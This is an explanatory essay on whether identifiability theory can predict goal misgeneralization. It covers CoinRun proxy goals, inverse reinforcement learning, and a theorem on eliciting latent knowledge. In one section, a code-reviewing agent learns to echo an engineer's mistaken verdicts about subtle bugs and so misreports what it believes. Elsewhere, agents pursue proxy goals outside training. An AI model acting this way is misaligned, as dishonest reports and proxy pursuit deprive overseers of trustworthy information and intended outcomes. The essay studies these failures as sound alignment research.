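# Can identifiability results predict when a learned goal will generalize correctly?

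## What does it mean for a goal to be identifiable?

In statistics, a quantity that nobody observes directly, such as the effect of a drug or the slope of a demand curve, is identifiable when the observable data determine its value. Economists developed much of the theory in the first half of the twentieth century. Machine-learning researchers now apply the concept to the hidden causes behind an image and to the reward behind a behaviour.

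Goal misgeneralization occurs when a trained AI system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than what its designers trained it to pursue. If the training data fit more than one goal, the system may learn the wrong one. Designers might therefore be able to use a theorem about what the data determine to predict whether a learned goal will carry over to new situations.

### What data can determine

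In an early case, the economist Philip Wright pointed out in 1915 that an apparent upward-sloping demand curve for pig iron was really a supply curve, traced out by shifting demand. Finding the demand curve would have required data in which supply shifted, not just more records of the same kind.

*The Identification Zoo* (Lewbel, 2018) surveys the many meanings of identification in econometrics. In its general sense, a parameter θ is identified if, given the model, unlimited data of the available type would determine θ uniquely. Let P(θ) be the distribution of observations that a value θ would produce. Then θ is identifiable when P(θ₁) = P(θ₂) implies θ₁ = θ₂. If two different values produce the same distribution, no estimation method can tell them apart, however large the sample. The model supplies assumptions about how the data arose, and Lewbel stresses that identification always rests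 on such assumptions, even in an experiment.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict. Latent factors are the hidden variables that generate what a system observes, such as the positions of the objects and the direction of the light in a picture of a room. Moran and Aragam (2026), in *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning*, give the classical example, in which each observation is a matrix B times a vector of factors z, plus noise. If the factors are independent standard Gaussians, one can rotate z, rotate B to compensate, and get the same distribution of observations. One can also renumber the factors or change their units. Renumbering and rescaling are harmless because the underlying factors stay the same. A rotation is worse because each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones.

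Most modern theorems therefore prove less than uniqueness. *Nonparametric Partial Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues, 2024) gives their general form: if two models produce the same distribution of observations, then they are equivalent, with the theorem specifying which differences are allowed between equivalent models. The answers that we cannot tell apart from the data form an equivalence class. How useful such a theorem is depends on the size of the class. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), a paper on identifiable deep models, notes that the class must be narrow enough to support meaningful conclusions.

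Part of the answer can be identifiable even when the whole is not. Dufour and Hsiao (2006) define a function of the parameters as identifiable if it takes the same value at all parameter settings that the data cannot tell apart.

### Intended goals, proxy goals and loss of capability

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment, and a reward function assigns a numerical reward to each step. The agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into actions, or into probabilities of actions. Training adjusts the policy to collect more reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) uses "goal" to mean a reward function, which is convenient because it makes goals comparable. The intended goal is the reward function that the designers want pursued. A proxy goal is a different reward function that agrees with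 the intended one on the training data. The two can disagree under distribution shift, when the situations the agent meets later differ from those it met in training.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of goal misgeneralization. A policy misgeneralizes its goal if, in a new environment, it earns low reward but its behaviour still looks goal-directed. Behaviour counts as goal-directed if the agent's path is more probable assuming that some reward function drives it than assuming that it comes from an arbitrary policy.

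The second half of that definition excludes cases where the agent just loses its capabilities. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows the difference using an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, alongside an expert bot that already knew the order. When Shah and colleagues flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a loss of capability. When they swapped the expert for a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent steered skilfully around every obstacle and followed the bot, collecting repeated penalties and doing worse than an agent that did nothing. Shah and colleagues also add to the definition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. Without this requirement, an agent that could not do the job might count as having the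 wrong goal.

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives a stricter definition. The agent must be optimal for the intended goal throughout training and, in the new situations, optimal for some other goal while doing very badly by the intended one. This is an idealization, since real agents are rarely optimal for anything, but it is the easiest of the three definitions to use in theorems. All three concern only behaviour, so a system can meet them without having an internal goal.

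### The coin and the end of the level

A simplified version of the platform game CoinRun shows how identifiability and goal misgeneralization connect. Langosco and colleagues found that CoinRun agents trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level mostly ran past it when it was placed elsewhere.

Suppose the reward for playing a level is

R = a × C + b × E

where C is 1 if the agent reaches the coin and 0 otherwise, and E is 1 if it reaches the end of the level and 0 otherwise. The designers care only about the coin, so they set a = 10 and b = 0. The learner has no access to those two numbers. It has only the levels it plays and the rewards it receives.

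In training the coin is always at the end, so C and E are equal in every episode and the reward is either 0 or a + b. Even with unlimited play, we can learn only that a + b = 10. The equivalence class is the line of all pairs (a, b) that add up to 10. In Dufour and Hsiao's terms, the sum is identifiable, but a and b individually are not.

In one additional level, the coin lies to the left of the starting point and the end lies to the right, and the agent has time to reach only one of them. The agent receives a if it takes the coin and b if it runs to the end. Either reward, together with the known sum, determines both numbers.

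| Candidate goal (a, b) | Reward with coin at the end | Reward for coin only | Reward for end only | Best choice if only one is in reach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 0), intended | 10 | 10 | 0 | Coin |
| (7, 3) | 10 | 7 | 3 | Coin |
| (3, 7) | 10 | 3 | 7 | End |
| (0, 10), proxy | 10 | 0 | 10 | End |

Separating a from b requires an episode in which the agent reaches the coin or the end, but not both. Moving the coin does not guarantee such an episode. If the coin sits halfway along the only corridor to the end, an agent that runs to the end picks it up on the way and again receives a + b.

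The answer also depends on what counts as data. Suppose an observer sees no rewards and only watches a perfect player in the original training levels. The player heads for the coin at the end whenever a + b is positive, so the observer learns only whether a + b is positive. Friedl and colleagues call this goal-environment ambiguity, in which two goals make exactly the same policies optimal in every training situation. There are also theorems about how much behaviour can reveal about reward in general.

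On the other hand, a forecast may not require the exact values of a and b. We can predict what an optimal agent does in the level with the coin on the left if we know whether a is larger than b. The goals (10, 0) and (7, 3) differ, but an optimal agent behaves the same way under both in that level.

Finally, the result holds only for the goals under consideration. Langosco and colleagues mention that running towards a tall wall could also explain what their agents did. If we add a third term to the formula, c times "wall reached", and the wall is always at the end, the extra level separates a from b + c but can't separate b from c. Nobody can list every feature that a neural network might pick up from an image, so any claim that the data determine the goal is implicitly limited to the candidates considered.

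### Three conditions for a correct goal

Rewards that determine a and b are normally not enough to make the coin agent go left when the coin is on the left. Three conditions matter: factor identifiability (the data determine the hidden variables, here the positions of the coin and the end), goal identifiability (the data single out one goal over those variables) and selection by training (training produces a system that pursues that goal). Each can fail while the other two hold.

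The image may not determine the factors. Suppose the game draws the coin and a worthless disc identically. Many training levels place the coin away from the end, so anyone who knew which object the agent had touched could work out a and b from the rewards. Training also works as hoped and produces an agent that goes for coins as best it can. But the image does not determine which object is the coin, so with one disc in each level, the agent picks the wrong object about half the time.

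The rotation described above is a subtler failure. The agent's internal variables might each mix the coin's position with the agent's position. This need not impair the agent, which can compute "coin reached" just as well from the mixtures, but it would mislead an outside forecaster who reads the first variable as "where the coin is".

Goal identifiability fails in the original set-up, where the coin is always at the end. Suppose the agent first watched unrewarded footage of levels with coins scattered everywhere, and so learned to represent coin and end separately and correctly. The rewards would still fix only a + b. Training might produce a coin-seeker anyway, because every learning method has an inductive bias, a tendency to prefer some solutions that fit the data over others. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that agents trained to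 reach particular objects were generally guided more by an object's shape than by its colour in unfamiliar situations. If the bias happens to favour coins, the agent generalizes correctly even though the data never singled out the correct goal. Goal identifiability is therefore not strictly necessary for success, but without it, predicting how the agent will generalize requires knowledge of the bias, which an identifiability theorem doesn't provide.

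Selection by training is the easiest case to overlook. Suppose the agent sees the coin and the end of the level perfectly, and one training level in a thousand puts the coin on the left. With unlimited play, those levels determine that a = 10 and b = 0. Yet an agent that always runs to the end averages 9.99 points per level, against 10 for the ideal agent, so a training process that stops at any score within one per cent of the best would accept it.

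Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove in general that if the share of training levels that tell the two goals apart is no larger than the error that training tolerates, then some policy is good enough in training and still pursues the proxy afterwards. Whether training would find that policy or an equally acceptable coin-seeker again depends on inductive bias. Shah and colleagues describe a similar case in a game, where an agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, although training had rewarded it for collecting apples and never for shields.

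### What a useful prediction would look like

The one-in-a-thousand example exposes the assumption, made in most identifiability theorems, that a model fits unlimited data exactly. Lachapelle and colleagues acknowledge that their own guarantees depend on it. Actual training uses a finite sample and stops early, at an approximate solution.

A nearly exact fit does not in general give a nearly correct answer. For a family of models that includes language models, if two models make identical predictions and meet a condition on their variety, their internal representations match up to an invertible linear map. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) explains why this breaks down when predictions are only nearly identical. Two models can be arbitrarily close by the usual measure, Kullback–Leibler divergence, while no linear map brings their representations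 close together. The differences can lie in outcomes to which the models assign almost no probability, so they barely affect the divergence. Similarly, the end-runner's error lies where it barely affects the training score. The paper does recover a guarantee by measuring closeness differently, so exact results can sometimes be extended to approximate fits, but this has to be shown case by case.

A theorem that is supposed to predict goal generalization should specify the shift it covers and rule out something that could otherwise happen. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) offers a helpful standard of this kind. It calls an agent weakly predictable under a particular shift if an observer can rule out at least one decision without knowing which internal model of the world the agent has, only that the model is consistent with the agent's past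 behaviour. The agent is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Many true statements about goal misgeneralization don't predict what a given agent will do. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the training environment is ambiguous between two sharply different goals, and the training method might return any agent that is capable in the training situations, then the method may return one that misgeneralizes. This is a sound warning, but it can't be wrong as a forecast about a given agent, because "may" is compatible with the agent either misgeneralizing or generalizing correctly.

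A useful prediction must be made before the test, because afterwards it is nearly always possible to find a proxy that fits what the agent did. It must name the shift, since an agent can keep the right goal under one change and lose it under another. It must also be falsifiable. Because training involves chance, starting with the network's random initial values, the prediction should cover many runs. For the coin agent, it might be that at least ninety of a hundred agents trained on these levels will go to the coin when it is to the left, the end is to the right and there is time to reach only one. If forty of the hundred run to the right, the prediction was wrong. The forecaster should also decide beforehand how to count agents that get stuck and reach neither, since they have lost a capability and their behavior is little evidence of their goal.

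## When does behaviour determine a reward function?

One way to predict what an agent will do in new conditions is to observe its current behaviour, infer which reward function would explain it, and work out what that reward function implies in the new conditions. The second step is called inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward function from a policy, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning derives a policy from a reward function.

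Inferring a reward function instead of copying behaviour makes sense if rewards carry over to new settings better than policies do. A driver's habits on one street plan are of little use on another, but the driver's trade-off between speed and comfort probably stays the same. Economists want to know people's preferences for a similar reason. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) cites Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people change their decision rules when government policy changes, so the old rules are a poor guide to a new policy's effects.

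In this literature, an environment consists of states, actions, transition probabilities (the chance of each next state after each action) and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now. The reward function is separate from the environment, so the same reward function can be used in many environments.

### Why one environment is not enough

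Even if an observer knows an agent's whole policy in one environment, without noise, many reward functions fit that policy. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so it fits whatever the agent does.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give a less trivial example. An agent in a grid with walls takes the shortest path to square x from wherever it starts. Square x may be the only rewarding square, or square y, which lies on some of the shortest paths, may also be rewarding, but less so. Both explanations predict the same behaviour with this arrangement of walls. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least eleven steps away and y at most four, an agent that values y enough will go to y instead.

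Amin and Singh separate two kinds of ambiguity. Representational unidentifiability covers differences between rewards that never affect behaviour. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding the same constant in every state leaves the optimal policies unchanged in every environment, so the rewards (1, 2, 3, 4) and (0, 1/3, 2/3, 1) for four states express the same goal. Amin and Singh also put the all-zero reward in this category, since no amount of observation can rule it out. Experimental unidentifiability covers rewards that fit the behaviour seen so far but would lead to different behaviour in some other environment. The ambiguity in CoinRun between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level is of this second, harmful kind.

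More environments can remove experimental unidentifiability, and an experimenter who can set the transition probabilities freely needs only a few. Amin and Singh's algorithm begins with a knockout tournament that pairs up the states and gives the agent one action that stays put and another that moves to the partner state. The agent's choice reveals which of the two it prefers. One environment can test all the pairs at once, so about log₂ d environments are enough to find the best of d states, and a similar tournament finds the worst. In each remaining state, the algorithm then offers the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and to the best with probability 1 − α. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the state's reward on a scale from worst to best. The algorithm finds this α by binary search, for all states in parallel.

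The total is of order log(d/ε) environments for d states and an accuracy of ε. For a thousand states and an accuracy of 0.001, that is about thirty. The result assumes a perfectly optimal agent, a reward that depends only on the state, and an experimenter with complete control over the physics. Real experimenters have less control and can perhaps only build walls in a maze. For them, Amin and Singh propose picking, at each step, the available environment that eliminates the most candidate rewards. If ambiguity remains after the agent has been observed in every available environment, further experiments in those environments cannot remove it.

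### What a noisy agent reveals

A perfect optimizer's behaviour shows which action is best but not by how much. An agent that sometimes takes inferior actions, and takes them less often the worse they are, reveals more about its reward. Cao and colleagues study entropy-regularized agents, which behave this way. Such an agent maximizes its discounted reward plus a bonus for randomness, which amounts to receiving r(s,a) − λ log π(a|s) at each step. Here r(s,a) is the reward for action a in state s, π(a|s) is the probability of choosing that action, and λ > 0 sets the size of the bonus.

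Let V(s) be the most that such an agent can expect to collect from state s onwards, and let s' be the next state. The best policy is then

π(a|s) = exp( [ r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] − V(s) ] / λ )

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(s,a) = λ log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s')]

The observer knows the policy, the transition probabilities, γ and λ, but not V. Cao and colleagues prove that replacing V in the formula with any function v of the state gives a reward for which the observed policy is optimal, so the policy does not constrain V.

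The proof is mostly substitution. The value function of an entropy-regularized agent must satisfy

V(s) = λ log Σₐ exp( [ r(s,a) + γE[V(s')] ] / λ )

If we build r from an arbitrary v, the term r(s,a) + γE[v(s')] equals λ log π(a|s) + v(s). Since the action probabilities add up to one, the exponentials add up to exp(v(s)/λ), so the right-hand side becomes v(s) and v satisfies the equation. Only one function satisfies it for a given reward, so v is the value function, and the observed policy follows from it.

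Counting unknowns gives the same answer. With n states and k actions, the reward has nk entries, but the policy has only n(k − 1) independent numbers because the probabilities in each state must add up to one. The n missing numbers are the values v(s).

Any two rewards that explain the same policy therefore differ by a term of the form u(s) − γE[u(s')], a change known as potential shaping. It shifts reward between the present step and later ones while leaving every choice as attractive as before. We can't tell from behaviour in one environment whether an agent likes an action for its own sake or for where it leads. Cao and colleagues point out that many popular methods resolve this ambiguity by tacitly treating v as constant, which amounts to assuming that the agent doesn't look ahead.

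### Two rooms and three rewards

For example, suppose an agent lives in two rooms, A and B, and has two buttons. "Stay" keeps it where it is and "switch" moves it to the other room. Let λ = 1 and γ = 0.5. The true reward, which we call the room reward, is 1 for each step the agent starts in B and 0 for each step it starts in A.

Both rooms offer the same two destinations, so being in B is worth 1 more than being in A. Discounting that difference by one step gives the button that leads to B an advantage of 0.5 over the other button. The agent therefore presses it with probability e^0.5 / (1 + e^0.5), or about 62%, in either room.

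Potential shaping subtracts u(s) − γE[u(s')] from a reward. Setting u = 1 in B and 0 in A gives the button reward, which is 0.5 for pressing "switch" in A or "stay" in B and 0 otherwise. Setting u = 2 in B instead gives the crossing reward, which is 1 for pressing "switch" in A, −1 for pressing it in B, and 0 for "stay". All three rewards lead to the same 62%.

The table shows how often an agent with each reward presses the button that favours room B, first in the original rooms and then after three changes. One change makes the agent more patient. Another makes the door unreliable, so "switch" works only half the time. The last swaps the buttons' wiring, so "stay" moves the agent and "switch" keeps it in place.

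| Reward | Original rooms | More patient agent (γ = 0.9) | Unreliable door | Swapped buttons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room reward (true) | 62% | 71% | 58% | 62% |
| Button reward | 62% | 62% | 62% | 38% |
| Crossing reward | 62% | 52% | 66% | 18% |

An observer who has seen the agent only in the original rooms can't tell whether it will head for B or A once someone swaps the buttons. The observer could tell after also watching the agent with the unreliable door, or after also watching a more patient agent with the same reward function in the original rooms.

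Cao and colleagues prove this in general. Suppose two agents share a reward but have different discount factors or transition probabilities. Each policy gives an expression for the reward, with its own unknown value function, and the two expressions must be equal:

λ log π₁(a|s) + v₁(s) − γ₁E₁[v₁(s')] = λ log π₂(a|s) + v₂(s) − γ₂E₂[v₂(s')]

This gives one linear equation for each state-action pair, so there are nk equations in 2n unknowns. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any choice, so one degree of freedom always remains. If that is the only degree of freedom left, the two policies determine the reward up to a constant.

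Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a condition that anyone who knows the transition probabilities can check. For each action a, write Tₐ for the matrix of transition probabilities, and place I − γ₁Tₐ (first environment) next to I − γ₂Tₐ (second environment). Stack these blocks for all actions. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if the resulting matrix has rank 2n − 1. For the original rooms and the unreliable door, the matrix is:

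| Action and state | Original, A | Original, B | Unreliable, A | Unreliable, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Stay" in A | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| "Stay" in B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| "Switch" in A | 1 | −0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| "Switch" in B | −0.5 | 1 | −0.25 | 0.75 |

The first two columns have the same sum as the last two. This is the only dependency, so the rank is 3, as required for two states.

A second discount factor in the same environment helps only if the actions differ enough in their effects. Rolland and colleagues show that the differences between the actions' transition matrices, stacked together, must have rank n − 1. The two rooms meet this condition. If both buttons did the same thing, the differences would all be zero, and changing the discount factor would reveal nothing.

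Two environments are far fewer than Amin and Singh's algorithm needs, because a noisy agent's behaviour shows how strongly it prefers one option to another, not just which it prefers, as with a perfect agent. But the observer has to know λ to recover the scale of the reward, since doubling both the reward and λ leaves the policy unchanged.

Rolland and colleagues prove that no number of environments makes the reward fully identifiable if part of the state evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions, as the weather does. An agent might receive more reward when the sun is out, but if it can't change the weather, that extra reward never affects its choices.

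### Which ambiguities matter

The sunshine example also suggests that a forecaster doesn't need to identify the reward fully. If the agent can't influence the weather in the new environment either, its taste for sunshine won't affect its behaviour there. Rolland and colleagues show that rewards recovered from two environments lead to optimal behaviour in a third if and only if watching an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. In their 400-state grid world with random wind, the reward stayed unidentifiable however many experts they observed. But the reward recovered from four experts, each adapted to a different distribution of wind, produced the right policy under wind conditions that none of the four had faced.

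*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) builds a general framework on this idea. A source of data is good enough for a later use of the reward if any two rewards that would have produced the same data would also serve that use equally well. Most kinds of data the paper covers are sufficient for finding an optimal policy in the environment that the data came from. Rewards that differ only by potential shaping, for instance, have the same optimal policies in that environment.

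Predicting behaviour in a new environment requires knowing much more about the reward, especially if the reward can depend on where an action leads. In the earlier example of the unreliable door, an agent in room A that presses "switch" reaches B half the time. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for arriving in B and 0 for failing, and another gives 0 for arriving and 1 for failing. Both give 0.5 on average, so behaviour with this door cannot distinguish them. Once someone repairs the door, pressing "switch" gives 1 under the first reward function and 0 under the second.

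Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom is complete. Whatever expected rewards we choose for the states and actions whose transition probabilities change, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and has exactly those expected rewards in the new environment. Cao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that r(s,a) stays the same when the transition probabilities change. This assumption is reasonable if the agent cares about being in a room or pressing a button, but wrong if it cares about the outcome of a gamble whose odds have changed.

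### From an exact fit to a reward that transfers

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows each policy exactly. With a finite number of demonstrations, the observer can only find a reward under which the observed agents are nearly optimal. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example in which inferring a reward this way fails badly.

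There are two states, 0 and 1, and the true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0. In one environment, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75, whatever the agent does. In the other, that probability is 0.25, except that taking action 0 in state 0 raises it by a small amount β. The rank condition holds for every β above zero, so perfect knowledge of both policies would determine the reward. But actions make almost no difference in either environment, so the agents act almost at random. The reversed reward, −1 in state 1, explains this behaviour nearly as well as the true one. In a third environment, where an agent in state 1 can stay or leave, the reversed reward gives it an incentive to leave the state with the higher true reward.

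A rank is either full or not, so it can't show how close two environments are to being redundant. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace it with an angle. In the space of all rewards, the changes that one environment can't detect form a flat subspace, and two environments together leave undetected only what lies in both subspaces. If the subspaces are almost parallel, a small error in the fit leaves a long, thin region of candidate rewards, some of them far from the truth. The relevant tilt is the second principal angle θ. (The first is always zero, because every environment is blind to an added constant.) If both observed agents are within ε̂ of optimal under the recovered reward, then a new agent that optimizes this reward falls short of the best possible true score, in any environment, by at most

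ε = ε̂ / ( C sin²(θ/2) )

where C depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the bound four times as large. In a grid world with two experts, one facing north wind and the other east wind, stronger wind widened the angle, and the recovered reward then transferred better to south wind.

This result is close to what a forecaster wants, since it covers approximate fits and unseen environments. But for the usual entropy bonus, the bound grows exponentially with the effective planning horizon, 1/(1 − γ), so it is informative only if the fit is extraordinarily good. It is also a worst-case bound, so transfer can work well even where the bound gives no useful guarantee. For a single expert, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove the more modest result that the recovered reward transfers approximately to environments whose largest principal angle with the original is small.

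If some environments are more informative than others, an observer should choose carefully which ones to use. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume that demonstrations are hard to collect and that the environment is easy to change. Their method first cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate of the reward, and then collects demonstrations in those expected to be most informative. They prove that the error in a new environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations. The other comes from aspects of the reward that matter in the new environment but can't be inferred from behaviour in any available one, so more demonstrations don't reduce it.

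In tests with 100 random mazes, a version without the initial cycle did as well with 20 demonstrations as simple rotation through the mazes did with 100 demonstrations. It often chose mazes in which the agent couldn't reach any goal. When an agent wanders evenly through an open maze without reachable goals, its behaviour shows that all the squares within reach are worth the same to it.

An observer who can't get more data has to act despite the ambiguity. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, calculate how much loss this could cause. For each possible decision, they find the loss under the least favourable reward that still fits the data, then choose the decision for which this loss is smallest. That smallest loss measures how uninformative the data are for the purpose at hand, whereas Skalse and colleagues' framework gives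 only a yes or no. If the decision is to name a single reward, the safest choice may be one that doesn't fit the data, just as the point closest to all parts of a ring is its centre, which isn't on the ring.

Hao, van der Laan and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study how estimation errors affect transfer. Estimating the reward in the old environment and then using it in the new one carries the errors over. They instead solve the equations for both environments together, as a minimax problem, and show that errors in the old environment's equation then affect the result much less. However, they first have to pick one reward from the equivalence class by a normalization, such as setting the reward of a reference action to zero. In the two rooms, setting the reward of "stay" to zero selects the crossing reward. Even a perfect estimate of that reward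 would predict the wrong direction after the swap, because the true reward doesn't satisfy the normalization.

### Agents of unknown rationality

Everything so far assumes that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann drop this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They describe an agent by a pair (p, R), where R is its reward and p, the planner, is the procedure that produces a policy from a reward. The planner contains all the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the policy π = p(R).

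For any policy and any reward, some planner produces that policy from that reward. A chess player who loses every game may want to win and play badly, or want to lose and play well. More generally, if a planner p and a reward R fit the behaviour, so do the reward −R and a planner that minimizes wherever p maximizes. Observing more environments doesn't distinguish the two pairs, because they produce the same behaviour in all of them.

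Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help either. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of the pair. Any pair that fits can generate the policy, so it can't be much simpler than the policy. Some absurd pairs come very close to that minimum. One combines a reward of zero with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed policy. Another rewards the agent for doing whatever it does and has a planner that looks only one step ahead. A sensible account of a person's desires and biases is longer because it has to specify which actions are mistakes. The reversed version of that account is about as simple as the original. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what the agent wants or how it errs that don't come from observation.

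One objection is that the same argument would count against simplicity in physics, where it seems to work well. Physicists split what they observe into laws and initial conditions, and one could invent degenerate splits there too. Defenders can answer that a simple theory may predict behaviour very well without dividing it into the planner and reward that we would recognize. It is also doubtful that people have a single reward function for a theory to find. The argument is only semi-formal, because program length depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that nobody has settled what counts as a reasonable language.

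Another reply is that most agents are roughly rational. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's guarantees, like those of Villin and colleagues, still hold if the demonstrator is slightly suboptimal, but with an additional error term. This is useful in practice, but it assumes that the agent is close to optimal for the reward in question, which behaviour alone can't establish.

The most helpful reply for forecasting is to ask, as Skalse and colleagues do, what the reward is for. An assistant that wants to help the chess player must know whether to aim for wins or losses, and the wrong answer is disastrous. Someone who only wants to predict the next game doesn't need to know, because both accounts predict another loss. A forecast is threatened by explanations that agree on the games seen so far but disagree on later ones. The planner that merely outputs the observed policy is one such explanation,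 because it doesn't specify what the agent would do in a state that the policy doesn't cover.

### Observers and trainers

Anyone who studies a finished AI system from the outside is in the observer's position, and so are developers who fit a reward model to people's stated preferences. Even observers who don't try to infer a reward face limits on what they can predict from past behaviour.

A trainer who writes the reward function doesn't need to infer the intended goal, but training can leave undetermined which goal the agent pursues. Suppose a trainer writes the room reward and trains an agent in the original rooms until it presses the correct button exactly 62% of the time, which gives it a perfect training score. An agent with the button reward or the crossing reward would have earned the same score, but it would mostly head for room A after the swap.

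This trainer can satisfy the theorems' rank condition by adding the unreliable door to the training environments. If the agent then behaves optimally in both environments, and if a single reward underlies its behaviour everywhere, that reward must be the room reward up to a constant, and the agent will still behave correctly when the buttons are swapped. The assumption of a single reward is the weak point, because a neural network might instead learn one habit for the reliable door and another for the unreliable one. Such a network would pass every test in training, and the rank condition would not help predict which habit it would follow when the buttons are swapped.

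## What can be predicted when several goals fit the training data?

An agent with a perfect training score may have learned the intended goal, a proxy for it, or a set of habits that serve no single goal. Several recent theorems establish how much anyone can predict about such an agent from its training or past behaviour alone. Friedl and colleagues consider trainers who know which goal they rewarded but not which one the agent acquired. Bellot and colleagues mostly consider an observer who knows the agent's goal but not its beliefs about the world.

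Both papers describe the environment with a causal model, in which each variable has a mechanism that produces it from its direct causes. Friedl and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, graphs that contain the agent's decision and its utility (the score it receives) as well as the variables that describe the environment. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before it chooses. A distribution shift changes the mechanisms of one or more variables and leaves the other mechanisms unchanged.

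### When training may return the wrong agent

Friedl and colleagues treat an agent as a map from shifts to policies. It finds out which shift has occurred and responds with a policy. The agent is robustly capable on a set of situations if its policy is optimal in each of them. Let S be the set of training situations, U the training objective and Ũ some other utility function. Ũ substantially diverges from U if, in some possible situation, every policy optimal for Ũ does very badly by U.

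Goal-environment ambiguity occurs when U and such a Ũ make exactly the same policies optimal throughout S. In that case, their central lemma implies that if a training method could return any agent that is robustly capable on S, it may return one that misgeneralizes its goal.

The proof uses an agent that understands the world correctly and optimizes Ũ in every possible situation. In the training situations, its policies are optimal for Ũ and therefore, by ambiguity, for U. It is robustly capable on S, so training may produce it. But in some situation, every policy that is optimal for Ũ does very badly by U. That situation must be outside S, because the two goals have the same optimal policies on S. The agent therefore misgeneralizes outside S. In CoinRun, this is the agent that always runs to the end of the level.

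The proof would also work under a weaker condition than full ambiguity, that the two goals share at least one optimal policy in every training situation. Suppose the designers care only about the coin, while the agent also wants to shut every door it passes, and wants this more than the coin. If there is always time for both in training, shutting the doors and taking the coin is optimal for both goals. The environment isn't formally ambiguous, because leaving the doors open is also optimal for the designers' goal but not for the agent's. In a level with time for only one of the two, the agent shuts the door and leaves the coin. Conversely, if an agent pursues one fixed goal everywhere and scores perfectly in training, it can misgeneralize only if its goal and the intended one meet this weaker condition.

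The lemma's premise, however, doesn't restrict training to agents with one fixed goal. An agent that goes for the coin in every training level and for the end of the level everywhere else is also robustly capable on S, even if the training levels distinguish the two goals. The same is true of an agent that becomes incompetent outside the training levels. Taken literally, the premise allows goal misgeneralization with or without ambiguity, along with every other kind of failure. Ambiguity only matters if we have some reason to expect a single goal. A trainer also needs this assumption to use the rank condition from inverse reinforcement learning.

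### Honest answers and the evaluator's answers

Friedl and colleagues developed the lemma for the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed in 2021. An AI system may know things that its developers can't observe. The problem is to train it to honestly report what it believes, including about those things.

For example, suppose an agent reads pieces of code and predicts whether each one is correct. It scores 1 if its answer matches a human engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. An honest agent gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an evaluation simulator gives the answer it expects from the engineer. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) uses the original names for these two, "direct translator" and "human simulator".

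If the engineer is right about all the training code, the honest agent and the simulator both get perfect scores. They differ on adversarial code whose flaws are too subtle for the engineer to notice. The training environment is therefore ambiguous between the truth and the engineer's opinion, so by the lemma, an indifferent training method may return the simulator.

Friedl and colleagues also prove a theorem about engineers who make learnable mistakes, meaning that the agent's best guess about the verdict sometimes differs from its best guess about the truth. Suppose the engineer overlooks 80% of a certain type of bug. An agent that spots such a bug does best to call the code correct, because the engineer probably will too. Every robustly capable agent is then dishonest about those bugs. Random mistakes are less harmful. If the engineer overlooks one bug in ten, with no pattern that the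 agent could learn, the best prediction of the verdict on faulty code is still "incorrect".

This second theorem guarantees a failure, whereas the first only allows for one. But a failure caused by learnable mistakes isn't goal misgeneralization, because the training reward was wrong and the agent learned the goal it rewarded. If the developers remove every piece of code that the engineer misjudges, failure is no longer guaranteed but is still possible.

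### How to escape the theorem

Friedl and colleagues define a training method as indifferent between two agents if it may return either "for all the developers know". The premise is therefore partly about the developers' ignorance. An actual training run, with given initial values and a given order of examples, returns one particular network. The theorem shows that correct feedback alone can't make developers certain of the result, but it gives no probability of misgeneralization.

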